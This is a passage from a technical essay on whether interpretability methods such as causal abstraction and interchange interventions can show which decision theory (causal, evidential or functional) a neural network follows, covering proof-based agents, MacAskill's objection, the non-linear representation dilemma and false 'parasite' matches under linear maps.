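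An experimenter can test whether a network uses a graph of this kind. The high-level model would have a variable for each possible arrow, such as the arrow from *F* to another agent's behaviour. The base question could be a twin prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares give. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. The functional theorist cooperates. The experimenter then replaces the activations that represent the arrow with those from a gene question, where the arrow is absent. If the network uses such a graph, the twin's probability of cooperating is now the same for both acts, so defection is worth $1,000 more and the network should defect. If the gene question offers a sure sum large enough to be the best choice there, the switch to defection can't come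 from carrying over a preference for the extra $1,000.

Passing this test across different stories would be good evidence that the network has a general representation of subjunctive dependence. But if the question spells out the graph's arrows, a match shows only that the network uses a graph it is given, and leaves open whether it can construct one itself.

To test whether a network places the arrows correctly, the experimenter has to describe the systems without giving it the arrows. She can then check cases with clear answers. The network should represent an arrow between two programs compiled from the same code, but none between two calculators of the same colour. But she can't test how the network decided where the arrows go, because there is no high-level model of that step to compare it with.

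Abram Demski, who works on these theories and commented on MacAskill's essay, replies that causal decision theorists also take a graph as given. He suspects that logical dependence could be easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might quickly infer that it controls the simulation, and learn only later that the two run on separate computers. That seems plausible for a network trained against its own copies. However, if such a network had only seen correlations of this kind, it might draw an arrow wherever it saw a correlation, including correlations involving genes. Demski concedes that a graph learned this way might not work for functional decision theory.

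### Searching for proofs

Other proposals replace the graph with proofs about programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2014 paper, used provability logic, the logic of what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to study cooperation between programs. One such program, FairBot, reads its opponent's code and looks for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

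Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives this result using Löb's theorem. Let *P* be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If *P* has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates, so *P* is true. The formal system can prove this implication. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*" also proves *P*. The proof therefore exists, and both programs find it and cooperate.

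A high-level model of FairBot has a variable for whether it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates, and an experimenter could swap that variable's value between runs with different opponents. The test would also need opponents whose code differs from the network's own but provably behaves the same way. Otherwise, a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of its own code would match the network just as well. Even a perfect match would support only part of functional decision theory, because FairBot never evaluates what would happen if its procedure returned a different output.

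An agent could evaluate its possible acts by searching for proofs of statements such as "if I return this act, I get this much", but these statements can mislead it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) stresses that this can happen even to an agent that knows everything about its world and only has to choose the larger pile of money. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10. Let *S* be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing", and suppose the agent takes the $5 as soon as it proves *S*. If *S* has a proof, the agent takes the $5. This makes the first half of *S* true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves that *S* is true if provable. By Löb's theorem, it then proves *S* and takes the $5.

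Demski points to modal UDT, a relative of functional decision theory, as a toy model in which what a deterministic agent can prove gives it a well-defined set of possibilities. The agent goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action it can prove leads to the outcome it is considering. In the example, it looks for a way to get $10 before it considers anything worse.

Changing the order doesn't remove every such trap. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) discusses an agent that must decide whether to cross a bridge, which a troll will blow up if the agent crosses as a result of an inconsistency in its own logic. The agent first supposes that it can prove crossing is bad. It would then cross only if its logic were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge, so crossing would be bad. By Löb's theorem, the agent can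 therefore prove that crossing is bad without the supposition, and it doesn't cross, even though its logic may be consistent.

The paper describes a repair that removes the requirement for the agent to derive its suppositions from provable "if" statements. The agent can then believe that crossing would go well, regardless of what its proofs imply. But the repair doesn't settle which suppositions the agent should use. *Embedded Agency* objects that calling them subjective, or invented by the agent, doesn't clear up the mystery.

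An experimenter could distinguish the graph from this kind of proof search by replacing the network's forecast of its own choice. In the choice between $5 and $10, she would change the forecast to "I will take the $5". A network that intervenes on *F* would still value the other option at $10, but one that relies on logical "if" statements may accept almost any value for it, because it now treats "I will take the $10" as false. She would also have to set a maximum proof length, since a network has a fixed number of layers and a proof search can go on indefinitely.

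### MacAskill's objection

With either method, functional theorists need to know which physical systems run their decision procedure. MacAskill argues that there is no fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of a result exactly when ours would not. If the sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum, but if people there use it for positive numbers, the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. In his view, there are only two physical processes and a choice of how to interpret them. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's procedure would then also depend on an arbitrary interpretation, and so would the functional theorist's decision.

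He also worries that far too many systems would count as copies, because on most accounts of computation, one physical process can run many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to match the agent's procedure, she would have to suppose that the economy changes with her decision. A blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, asks about near-copies, such as whether a change in Claude Opus 4.6's algorithm would change Claude Opus 4.7's.

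One commenter on MacAskill's essay replied that the problem itself determines how to read the outputs. A simulation that returns "une boîte" corresponds to an agent who says "one box", because the predictor fills the box after either. This answers the calculator example well, because an output's effects are physical facts, and they are what the agent cares about in Newcomb's problem. The reply is less helpful for the economy example, where the problem is that the system's internal workings match by accident.

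Demski accepts that a satisfactory account of computation should not imply that every process runs many algorithms at once, and he calls this one of the main obstacles. He also thinks there are other reasons we need a fact about which computations are running, such as to say whether an organism is suffering. This makes MacAskill's position harder to hold, but it doesn't show that such a fact exists.

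In another reply, which is more useful for an experiment, Demski compares logical suppositions to a Bayesian's prior probabilities, which are also subjective. If that is right, a researcher can ask which systems a network represents as running its procedure without settling which ones actually do. A network that wrongly represented the economy as a copy of itself would be applying functional decision theory to false information, but its calculation could still match the model.

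Functional theorists may disagree about what the model should predict. In the gene questions described earlier, a benefactor fills the boxes of people who carry the gene. MacAskill describes a similar case in which someone reads a physical sign of how people will choose and fills their boxes accordingly. He expects functional theorists to treat this person as a predictor and take one box. A commenter who posts as Vaniver disagrees, because the sign comes before the decision and doesn't depend on it. The prediction that a functional theorist takes both boxes relies on Vaniver's graph. An experimenter should avoid the dispute by having the gene fill the box without anyone inspecting it, or test both versions of the model.

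### Whether causal abstraction could supply the fact

Geiger and colleagues' account of implementation suggests defining two systems as running the same procedure if the same high-level model is a constructive abstraction of both. This is stricter than requiring their states to match. For an economy to count as running a decision procedure, it would have to respond to interventions as the procedure does, including swaps of internal values that never happen without intervention. A system that resembled the procedure only by accident would almost certainly fail this test.

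The definition still needs a list of permitted mappings, because if any mapping were allowed, almost any system with the right behaviour would pass. Whether MacAskill's calculators count as doing the same calculation, for example, depends on whether the mapping may reverse the sign of the output. Causal abstraction gives a definite answer under either rule, but it doesn't determine which rule to use.

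Whether a network runs the agent's procedure also depends on how detailed the high-level model is. A lookup table that always gives the agent's answers runs the procedure if the model contains only a question and an answer, but not if it also contains probabilities and expected utilities. Yudkowsky and Soares allow their two calculators to differ in design, which favours the coarse model. But they also write of an agent's decision *process*, which suggests a more detailed model, since two processes can compute the same function by different steps.

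Even if everyone agreed on the mappings and the level of detail, sharing an algorithm wouldn't be the same as subjunctive dependence. Overwriting an activation in one copy of a network has no effect on another copy. To treat *F* as a single variable, a researcher would have to describe both copies as one low-level system and overwrite the matching activations in both at once. MacDermott and colleagues note that a causal model has to specify how to intervene on each variable as well as how to measure it, so the researcher is free to define the intervention this way.

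The same construction also works for the pink calculators. A researcher can combine their colours into one variable and define an intervention on it as repainting both. Every prediction about the combined variable will be correct, because she allows only interventions that keep the colours equal. Causal abstraction can therefore establish that two systems work alike under a given set of mappings, but the claim that an agent should suppose the systems change together has to come from functional decision theory.

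### A model of oneself that fits inside oneself

An agent that follows functional decision theory also has to represent its own decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this isn't paradoxical, because a program can contain an accurate description of itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem shows how to write such programs, using a technique known as quining. An agent can also have a variable for its own output without knowing the value in advance.

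It is much easier for a network to contain a description of itself than to run it. A network processes an input in a fixed number of layers, and simulating itself layer by layer would use all of them, leaving none to use the result. The simulated network would also have to simulate itself, and so on. A language model that reasons in writing before it answers gets many more passes through its layers, but its reasoning can't include a complete run of that same reasoning, so in either case the network's model of itself has to be compressed.

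If a copy faces the same question, the stand-in can be as simple as "Whatever I answer, it answers", and Fiona's graph contains little more than that. A network could also have learned from human writing to treat the other player's choice as equal to its own whenever a question contains the word "copy" or "twin". A network with either the stand-in or this learned response would give the same answers to standard questions, and probably the same results under many swaps.

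A first check is to change the wording. One question could mention a twin sister who grew up elsewhere and reasons differently. Another could describe a second computer that loads the same weights and receives the same text, without calling it a copy. A network that responds to words like "twin" or "copy" will link the choices in the first question but not in the second. This check detects only a crude response to wording, since a network could have learned many phrasings.

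A better test asks the copy a different question from the one the network is answering, so that the network can't forecast the copy's answer by reusing its own. Suppose that a predictor fills the box only if a copy of the network, given a separate lottery question, prefers both boxes to a sure $600,000. By the textbook calculation, the copy should prefer both boxes when the lottery's chance of a full box exceeds 0.599, but a trained network might switch only at 0.65. The experimenter can measure the network's threshold from its own answers to lottery questions and then check which threshold it uses to forecast the copy's choice. A forecast that switches at 0.65 suggests that the network has information about itself, while one that switches at 0.599 suggests that it has learned how a rational agent is supposed to choose.

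The network could still have memorised its quirk as a separate fact. To check, the experimenter can intervene on the activations that the network uses to value the lottery, so that its own answers switch at 0.7, and apply the same intervention while it forecasts the copy. If the forecast also moves to 0.7, the network probably uses part of its own decision machinery to predict the copy. She would also need to check that the intervention doesn't change the forecast for an agent that clearly works differently, such as a program that always takes the sure sum. If the forecast for the copy doesn't move, the result is harder to interpret, because the network could be using either a stand-in stored separately from that machinery or a learned response to the word "copy".

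## Which mappings from network to algorithm should count

Every interchange test depends on an alignment map, and for the trained equality network a rotation was enough. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a linear map, so a researcher who finds no match with rotations could try a more flexible one. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if all invertible maps are allowed, a perfect match almost always exists, whatever the network does internally.

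### The theorem's premises

The theorem concerns a network, an algorithm and a set of inputs, and it has five premises.

1. The inputs are countable, so someone could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts are countable because each is a finite string from a finite vocabulary.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
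4. The algorithm fits the network's order of computation. Each of its variables can have a neuron of its own, with later variables in later layers and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the same answer as the algorithm on every input.

If all five hold, each layer has an invertible map under which the network and the algorithm agree after every interchange intervention. They agree even when an intervention swaps several variables at once, or takes a value from a run in which the experimenter had already made a swap.

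For a large language model, most of these premises are easy to accept. Most language models are transformers, and Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps all information about its input, if we ignore rounding. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a small trained network, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same activations. Reachability can fail in theory, because a model with a large vocabulary may have words that its last layer can never rank first, but earlier research found this to be rare. The most restrictive premise is that the network must behave as the algorithm does.

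### Why a match always exists

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. It gives new coordinates to the activation patterns that inputs can produce in the layer, chosen so that no two patterns share a value in any coordinate. This is possible because there are only countably many patterns, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values. The value of any one coordinate then identifies the whole pattern, and therefore the input. Any coordinate can stand for any of the algorithm's variables, because the input determines the variable's value.

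A swap combines coordinates from different runs, usually into a combination that no single run produces. The map has to translate this combination back into activations, and we can choose which ones when constructing the map. The algorithm determines what the answer should be after the swap. By the reachability premise, some pattern of activations makes the later layers give that answer. Small enough changes to that pattern don't change the answer, so uncountably many patterns give it, and we can pick one that we haven't used yet.

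The earlier lottery questions show how much freedom this gives. Take the pair in which evidential and causal theorists choose the sure sum on both the base and the source, and suppose that a network does too. One researcher pairs a coordinate with the evidential theorist's *p*₁, so she expects the network to answer "one box" after the swap. Another pairs the same coordinate with the causal theorist's *q* and expects "both boxes". The theorem provides one map that translates the swapped coordinates into activations that make the later layers answer "one box", and another that translates them into activations that produce "both boxes". The theorem applies even though neither theorist ever answers "one box" to a lottery question, because its premise only requires that some activations would produce that answer.

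So if two decision theories recommend the same acts on all the inputs considered, and both algorithms fit, any network that makes those choices and meets the other premises matches both perfectly. Evidential and functional decision theory, for example, recommend the same act on the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Even a network that stores a lookup table would match both, provided that its layers preserve the input. Distinguishing pairs can't help, because the map can produce whatever output each hypothesis predicts for them. If a researcher added inputs on which the theories recommend different acts, the network's ordinary answers would already rule one of them out, so interchange interventions with unrestricted maps would still add nothing to a behavioural test.

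### What flexible maps find in practice

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. The map in the proof assigns an output to each swap separately, so it is a kind of lookup table, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. To test which maps can be learned in practice, they repeated the distributed alignment search (DAS) experiments with three kinds of map. One left the neurons unchanged, one applied an orthogonal matrix as in the original work, and one was a reversible neural network, which can represent complicated non-linear functions.

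The first task was to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike in that both contain equal objects or both contain unequal ones. With linear maps, the two intermediate results (whether each pair is equal) were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first, as in the original experiment. With the non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect in all three layers, so it no longer gave evidence about where the network keeps these results.

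A non-linear map can find a quantity before the network has computed it. Suppose that a network compares a sure sum with a gamble, and that one layer holds the chance of winning, *p*, and the prize, *u*, while the next layer multiplies them. The map from (*p*, *u*) to (*pu*, *u*) is invertible as long as the prize is not zero. Take a base with a 0.5 chance of $1,000,000 and a source with a 0.7 chance of $800,000. Swapping the first coordinate replaces 500,000 with 560,000. Inverting the map then gives a chance of 0.56, which the next layer multiplies by 1,000,000 to get 560,000. The earlier layer seems to contain an expected utility, although the map does the multiplication. The swap fails only if it requires a chance above 1 and the network can't process that value.

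More surprisingly, the most flexible maps reached an IIA of over 80% on equality networks with random weights, where guessing would score about 50%. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because they don't solve the task.

Sutter and colleagues found the same with Pythia, a family of language models released at many sizes and stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. After full training, the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but those with 31 million and 70 million had not. Yet with random weights, models of all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly under the non-linear map. The two smallest models matched it less well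 after training than before.

A network that fails the task can still match the algorithm because of how researchers sample the swaps. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its original wrong answer, whatever the map. Such pairs are so rare in a random sample that they barely affect the average. Testers should therefore report ordinary accuracy beside IIA, and be suspicious if IIA is higher.

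For the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, IIA in the trained network stayed near 50% under all three kinds of map, even the flexible ones. The activations still contained the information, because no two inputs had the same activations. But the non-linear map did not exceed 55% even on the 1,280,000 swaps used to train it. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it exceeded 99% on those, so it had the capacity to memorise a small set but not a large one.

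Distances between activations suggest why. Sutter and colleagues compared pairs of inputs that agree on both equality results with pairs that differ on at least one. In the third layer, the closest pair that agreed was roughly 45 times closer than the closest pair that differed. For the raw inputs, the ratio was less than two. Training had brought the activations for inputs that agree on both results close together, so the first object's identity survived only in very small differences. The low score therefore reflects something about how the network organises information, although the theorem suggests that a sufficiently complicated map would raise it to 100%.

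### Putnam, Searle and Chalmers

Philosophers had a similar argument about physical systems in general. Geiger, Harding and Icard trace it to Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992, with an earlier version by Ian Hinckfuss. The argument was aimed at the early view of implementation, which requires only that a system's physical states map onto the program's states in the right order. On that view, even a rock can run a program. Its physical state changes from moment to moment, so we can label its first state with the program's first state, its second with the program's second, and so on. The labels cover only what did happen, not what the rock would have done with a different input.

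David Chalmers replied that most computations have states with several components. In his account, a system implements such a computation only if each component corresponds to a separate part of the system and the parts affect one another as the components do, including in situations that never arise. The rock fails this test because each label applies to its state as a whole.

Sutter and colleagues' theorem is harder to answer in this way, because its matches do have separate parts and hold under interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard it as a stronger triviality argument that plausibly affects all earlier causal accounts of implementation too. A defender of Chalmers could require the parts to be physically identifiable, such as groups of neurons, rather than coordinates defined by a map. This would rule out the theorem's matches, but it would also exclude the trained equality network,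 for which researchers found no good match between neurons and variables. The account therefore has to permit some re-descriptions of a network and forbid others.

### Implementations that don't explain

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation permissively, so they accept the theorem's matches as implementations. They compare the theorem to results such as Conant and Ashby's 1970 result that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Such results are usually welcomed because they let researchers infer an internal structure from successful behaviour alone.

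These matches may lack explanatory value. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, and perhaps how further training will change it. A task such as comparing two relations has no fixed list of instances, so new ones can always arise. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If she does this by judging each pair and comparing the judgements, she should also manage with arrows that point up or down, as long as she can tell them apart. The algorithm supports this prediction only if the new objects affect the same internal states as the old ones. There is little reason to expect that they will if the match depends on states unrelated to how she thinks.

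They cite some evidence that good matches have this predictive value. Huang and colleagues (2025) used only linear maps and found that locating an algorithm's variables in a model helped to predict the model's behaviour on variants of a task. In one task, the model had to output whether a price lay between two others, and the variants used other currencies, such as Turkish lira.

The same standard could apply to a decision calculation. Suppose further training teaches a network that a particular predictor is right only half the time. If the network calculates conditional expected utilities, it should take both boxes whenever this predictor appears, including in stories it wasn't trained on. A map built by the method of the proof gives no reason to expect this, because the changed network would need a new map, and we would have to know the network's new answers before we could construct it.

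This reply mostly shifts the problem rather than solving it. A researcher can easily call a match an implementation, but the claim people care about, that a network chooses as an evidential decision theorist does, is explanatory. To defend that claim, she still has to find out which maps support predictions.

### Linear maps, complexity penalties and new inputs

The theorem no longer applies if researchers may use only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard partly justify this restriction by arguing that later parts of a network can easily read out linearly stored information, so the network is more likely to use it. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the linear map's IIA rose during training along with the model's ability to do the task. A non-linear map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before training, so its score did not reflect what the model had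 learned.

Some networks store information non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that remember a sequence by giving each symbol a direction and each position a size, so that several symbols can share one line. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, though research on this is young. A network that stored its probabilities non-linearly could calculate conditional expected utility and still fail a linear test. A linear test must also specify which linear maps it allows, since the toy addition network failed under every rotation but passed once stretching was permitted. Linear maps can also produce false matches. Sutter and colleagues found that IIA under a linear map occasionally exceeded the model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

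Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers who used probes faced the same choice. Besides control tasks, they tried plotting accuracy against complexity and scoring probes by the length of the description they need. None of these became the accepted solution, and there is no agreement on how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity. Sutter and colleagues say their Pythia results incline them towards linear representations, but they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. They advise deciding case by case.

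A researcher comparing rival decision theories may not need to decide how much added map complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. She can test each candidate algorithm with the same class of maps and the same training examples, then repeat the test with increasingly flexible classes. If the evidential model matches the network under a rotation while the causal model needs a map with eight non-linear layers, that favours the evidential model. The comparison is less helpful if the candidates differ in size, since the map has to match more variables for a larger algorithm.

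Testing the map on new inputs is the most promising remedy, but its value depends on how new the inputs are. The high scores for random networks already came from held-out examples. In the Pythia experiments, the training and test sets shared no sentences, but they did share names. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names in the test set, the non-linear map no longer worked on the random network. On the trained network, it still matched perfectly, and the linear map's score remained reasonably high. This check separated a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't more clearly than any other in their experiments.

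This test doesn't yet separate a right algorithm from a wrong one, because it has been tried with only one algorithm on this task. A test of decision calculations would need to train a map for each candidate algorithm on some stories, such as boxes filled by a predictor, and test it on others, such as twins who choose whether to cooperate. If a map failed on the new stories, the reason would be ambiguous, because the map could be spurious or the network could calculate expected utilities in one kind of story and rely on a memorised answer in the other.

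### Several algorithms in one network

Even without flexible maps, one network can match several algorithms, or match one algorithm in several places. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to check all or nearly all the possibilities. Its main example is a network that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in different ways, such as "either, and not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

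The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tried to match the intermediate gates of two candidate algorithms to every group of neurons. They found 159 matches with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the other direction, deleting parts of the network and keeping each remaining circuit that still computed XOR, which gave them 85 circuits. For each circuit, they then looked for logic gates that fitted its neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, about 45,500 in all.

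Tests on other networks and logic gates gave similar results. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of perfect matches per network rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't single one out either. In a larger network that had learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

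These counts don't mean that a network runs thousands of different algorithms, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. That distinction makes sense when asking where a computation happens, but it matters less when asking which decision theory a network follows. A gate with two binary inputs also gives an experimenter very little to vary. Decision problems have payoffs and probabilities that can take many values, so a false match has more chances to fail. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. This is a reason to test one alignment map on Newcomb, lottery and smoking lesion questions together. Still, the 159 matches all passed the test perfectly, so a perfect score for the evidential model would not show that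 the causal model fails, and the researcher has to test both.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work the same way without first describing how they work. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if the same networks fit both. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task, then measure similarity by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into another's. If a network is no more similar to its own variants than to the other network, the score is 1 and the two probably share an interpretation. The score is 0 when each network is always more similar to its own variants.

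Sun and Toneva tried the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same solution scored high against each other. Networks with different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, and sorting networks scored 0.01 against counting networks, although all 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. On the task of completing sentences with the right name, earlier research had found that GPT-2 models use one mechanism and Pythia models another. Sun and Toneva's average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, with a few unexplained exceptions.

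A researcher could adapt this to decision theories by building reference networks that calculate conditional or interventional expected utility, then checking which ones a trained network resembles. She wouldn't need to learn a map for each of the algorithm's variables, but to make the variants she would need to know which parts of the trained network are irrelevant to its choices. The similarity measure is also linear, so two networks that perform the same calculation could score low because one stores its probabilities non-linearly.

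## False matches found with linear mappings

Even a researcher who allows only rotations or other linear maps can find a match that misdescribes the network. Suppose one layer of a language model has two activations. The gender activation is −1 if the subject of a sentence is a man and 1 if it is a woman, and the later layers don't use it. The verb activation makes the model continue with "is" when it is negative and with "are" when it is positive. Every test sentence has a singular subject, so the verb activation is always −0.5 and the model continues with "is".

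The researcher tests the absurd hypothesis that the model uses a singular verb for men and a plural verb for women. Copying either activation from a sentence about a woman into one about a man doesn't change the output, because the later layers ignore the gender activation and the verb activation is the same in both sentences. But if she rotates the activations by 45 degrees and copies one of the new coordinates, the difference of 2 in the gender activation adds 1 to both activations. The verb activation rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the model continues with "are".

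| Base | Source | Gender and verb activations after the swap | Model | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | 0, 0.5 | are | are |
| Woman | Man | 0, −1.5 | is | is |
| Man | Man | −1, −0.5 | is | is |
| Woman | Woman | 1, −0.5 | is | are |

The hypothesis fails only for pairs of women, where the swap changes nothing, so the model gives its ordinary answer. Testing only pairs of different genders would give an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%.

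### The dispute over interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call results of this kind interpretability illusions. In their account, the intervention combines a disconnected direction, which differs between inputs but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, which could affect the output but is the same for all inputs. Here the gender activation is the disconnected direction and the verb activation is the dormant one. Intervening along a line between them uses the variation in gender to change the verb activation.

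They found an example in GPT-2 Small on the task of completing a sentence with the correct name. They searched for the variable for the order of the names by applying distributed alignment search (DAS) to the feed-forward block of layer 8, which earlier research had found contributes little to the task. The block has 3,072 activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on its output. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output.

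The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that, on average, the model preferred the wrong name.

| What the swap copied | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

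In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on the part of the direction that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They therefore expect DAS to find false variables in many blocks that a network doesn't use for the task. They advise searching in the residual stream, through which all the information at that position must pass, and confirming any match by other means.

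Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a direction a network really uses can also contain a part the network ignores, because its natural activations can have components along the ignored directions.

Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns a number *x* into three activations, *x*, 0 and *x*, and returns twice the middle one plus the last. Both sides agree that the last activation carries the signal. Copying it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the ignored part of this direction, the output rises only to 1.8, so the direction loses 80% of its effect.

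However, this result depends on the vector's length. Removing the ignored part shortens the vector, which weakens the swap. If we restore its original length, the output is 5 again. The same happens with the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, because only one direction in this toy network affects the output. We therefore can't use this network to check whether their test separates true directions from false ones.

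Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that the preference for a name can fall by half without changing any answer, such as when its probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued in the original paper that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so a part that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it can't reverse the answer alone.

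Wu and colleagues are right that an ignored part doesn't by itself make a match false. But the result with random weights doesn't depend on anything the block learned, so it is hard to call it a discovery about the block.

### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) describes a broader kind of false match. It links a discriminative direction, which separates inputs that have some property from inputs that don't, to an unrelated steering direction, which changes the output predictably. This can happen even when the network uses both directions. For example, a network could use gender to choose pronouns and grammatical number to choose verb forms. The resulting "gender-to-number" variable would still be false because the network doesn't use gender to choose verb forms.

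They prove that such a match exists under an invertible linear map if three conditions hold:

1. Steering: some direction controls the output. Activations more than a distance *s* from zero along it always produce one output on the positive side and the other on the negative side.
2. Discrimination: another direction separates the inputs. Those with the property lie more than a distance *d* from zero on one side, and those without it lie more than *d* away on the other.
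3. Separation: *g*/*w* > (*m* + *s*)/(2*d*). Here *w* is the largest difference between inputs of the same class along the discriminative direction. Along the steering direction, *m* is the farthest that any natural activation lies from zero, and *g* is the smallest distance between a natural activation and either threshold.

The map measures how much the base and source differ along the discriminative direction, multiplies this by a factor *k*, and adds the result along the steering direction. If the inputs belong to different classes, they differ by more than 2*d*, and the shift has to move the activation past the threshold, which is guaranteed if *k* × 2*d* is at least *m* + *s*. If they belong to the same class, the shift must not change the output, so *k* × *w* has to be smaller than *g*. The separation condition guarantees that some *k* meets both requirements.

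In the gender example, suppose *d* is 0.9, *w* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.1. The verb activation is always −0.5, so *m* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.4. Any *k* between one third and two works, and the 45-degree rotation gives a *k* of one half.

The proof also assumes that the network already follows the algorithm on ordinary inputs, although the theorem doesn't state this. The gender model doesn't meet this condition, which is why the swap between two women failed. The theorem is therefore most worrying for networks that already give the right answers.

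A second theorem, for rotations, has stricter conditions because a rotation can't amplify a difference. The distance *d* must exceed *m* + *s*, and the variation within each class along the two directions together must be less than 2*g*. The gender example meets these conditions too.

The experiments used maps that Sutter and colleagues call rotation+linear. These maps rotate all the activations and then apply an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates, one of which the experimenter swaps. In Pythia-1b, such a map made the subject's gender control whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb, including on held-out sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. In Qwen2-1.5b, rotation+linear maps raised the odds of the intended verb about 17-fold at the best layer, compared with 8-fold for rotations. In GPT-2 Medium, both raised them about 12-fold.

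The other main experiment tested a variable that researchers had seriously proposed, unlike the false rule about gender and verbs. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If Llama-3.1-8B does the same, then copying the "carry-one" variable from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, into its computation of 27 + 64 should change its answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations. Sutter and colleagues found a match with rotation+linear maps, but concluded that it was a parasite feature.

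### A false probability variable

The experiments covered grammar, addition and the sentiment of short reviews, so applying their results to decision theory is an inference. A language model probably has a direction that separates descriptions of accurate predictors from descriptions of inaccurate ones, and another that steers it towards answering "one box". A linear map that linked the two directions would appear to have found *p*₁, the probability that the opaque box is full given one-boxing.

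A small network shows how close this false match can be. It stores the predictor's stated accuracy in one activation, which later layers do not use. A second activation, the score, equals the accuracy minus 0.5005, and the network takes one box if the score is positive. With the standard payoffs, it makes the same choices as an evidential decision theorist, but it never calculates an expected utility. If a researcher rotates the two activations by 22.5 degrees and copies one of the new coordinates from one run into another, the score changes by half the difference in accuracy between the two runs.

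| Base accuracy | Source accuracy | Score after the swap | Network | Evidential model after swapping *p*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.2445 | One box | One box |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.2445 | One box | One box |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.0505 | Both boxes | Both boxes |

After any such swap, the network takes one box if the two accuracies add up to more than 1.001, as the evidential model does. It therefore passes the test of swapping in both directions and the stricter test with pairs on either side of the boundary.

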